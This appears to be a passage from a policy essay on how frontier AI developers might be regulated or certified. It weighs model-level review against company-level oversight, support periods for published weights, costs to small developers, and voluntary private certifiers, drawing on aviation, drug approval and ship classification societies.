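Some written requirements would still be necessary, because without them a developer could deny that a fault was a fault. Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June about whether the Fable 5 jailbreak was serious, and they had no agreed standard for settling the question. Even a short list of requirements, covering for example help with biological weapons and the theft of weights, would give both sides a shared basis for judging faults.

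### Models that last for months

An airliner type stays in production for decades, whereas Ball points out that AI developers change the weights of their models almost weekly. Ball objects to any regulation that takes the model as its basic unit. If each update needed a 30-day review, a developer that released one every week would always have about four in the queue, and an urgent correction might wait behind a change to the model's tone.

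Ball would regulate the company instead, including its research practices, internal processes and all of its models. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, because many of its duties depend on the developer's size. Aviation regulates both the company and the design, and EASA lets an approved company make minor changes without seeking approval each time. A frontier developer with a good record could have the same freedom, with the regulator reviewing only changes that might affect safeguards or add dangerous capabilities. Somebody would have to define those changes by their effects rather than their size, since fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can remove a model's safeguards.

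Regulating only the company would leave users without information about the specific model they run. A hospital wants to know whether its version has a particular fault, and it cannot learn that from an assurance that the developer has good processes. Releasing a new model also does not remove the old one from other people's machines. The new model may have the same faults if the developer trained it on similar data, so the old model's defect records remain useful after that model is no longer in use.

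When a developer runs its own model, the model's short life makes the duty less burdensome. For published weights, which can stay in use indefinitely, lawmakers might prefer to set a fixed term. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will normally require makers of software and connected devices to deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Five years of corrections would be a lot of work for a developer that publishes several models a year, but users would know when support would end.

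### Does approval protect the largest companies?

Much of the cost of approval does not depend on a company's size. If certification cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on certification, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Large developers might then welcome regulation because it kept smaller ones out.

Salvador thinks this problem is manageable, because only very large projects would cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the government could subsidise newcomers. But *Certified Safe* also cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with the capabilities expected at that threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the threshold did not change, small companies would start to cross it, while better training methods would let other dangerous models stay below it.

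The FRONTIER Act gives newcomers fewer duties. A developer counts as large if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. This protects small companies from the heaviest costs, but a dangerous model is no safer because its developer is small.

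Salvador worries more that delay could slow American developers relative to foreign ones. Regulators get faster with practice. The US drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But some AI models remain their developer's best for less than 11 months.

Ball would address both problems by making certification voluntary and private. The government would authorise several private bodies, and a developer could choose one to confirm that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from claims over customers' misuse. Developers that stayed out would remain under ordinary law. The private bodies would compete on cost and methods, which might help small developers. They could also pass safety findings between companies that might otherwise not share them for fear of breaking antitrust law.

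A body that competes for customers may do so by being lenient. A Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies of 2008, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against competition through leniency, but Salvador doubts that a few frontier developers could support a competitive market of regulators, and expects private bodies to keep what they learn to themselves.

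Shipping has long used this arrangement. Private *classification societies* inspect ships, and shipowners pay them and can switch between them. The tanker Erika changed society in 1998, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. French courts later held its last society, RINA, partly responsible. The main societies now have an agreement that an owner must normally complete overdue repairs before a new society accepts the ship. Private certifiers of AI would need a similar rule so that a developer could not avoid fixing a defect by changing certifier.

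Voluntary certification would also leave out any developer that expected few lawsuits, such as one with no assets in the United States. And it could provide little assurance about models with published weights. Ball accepts that the developers of these models cannot guarantee several of the safeguards that certification might require, because anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards.
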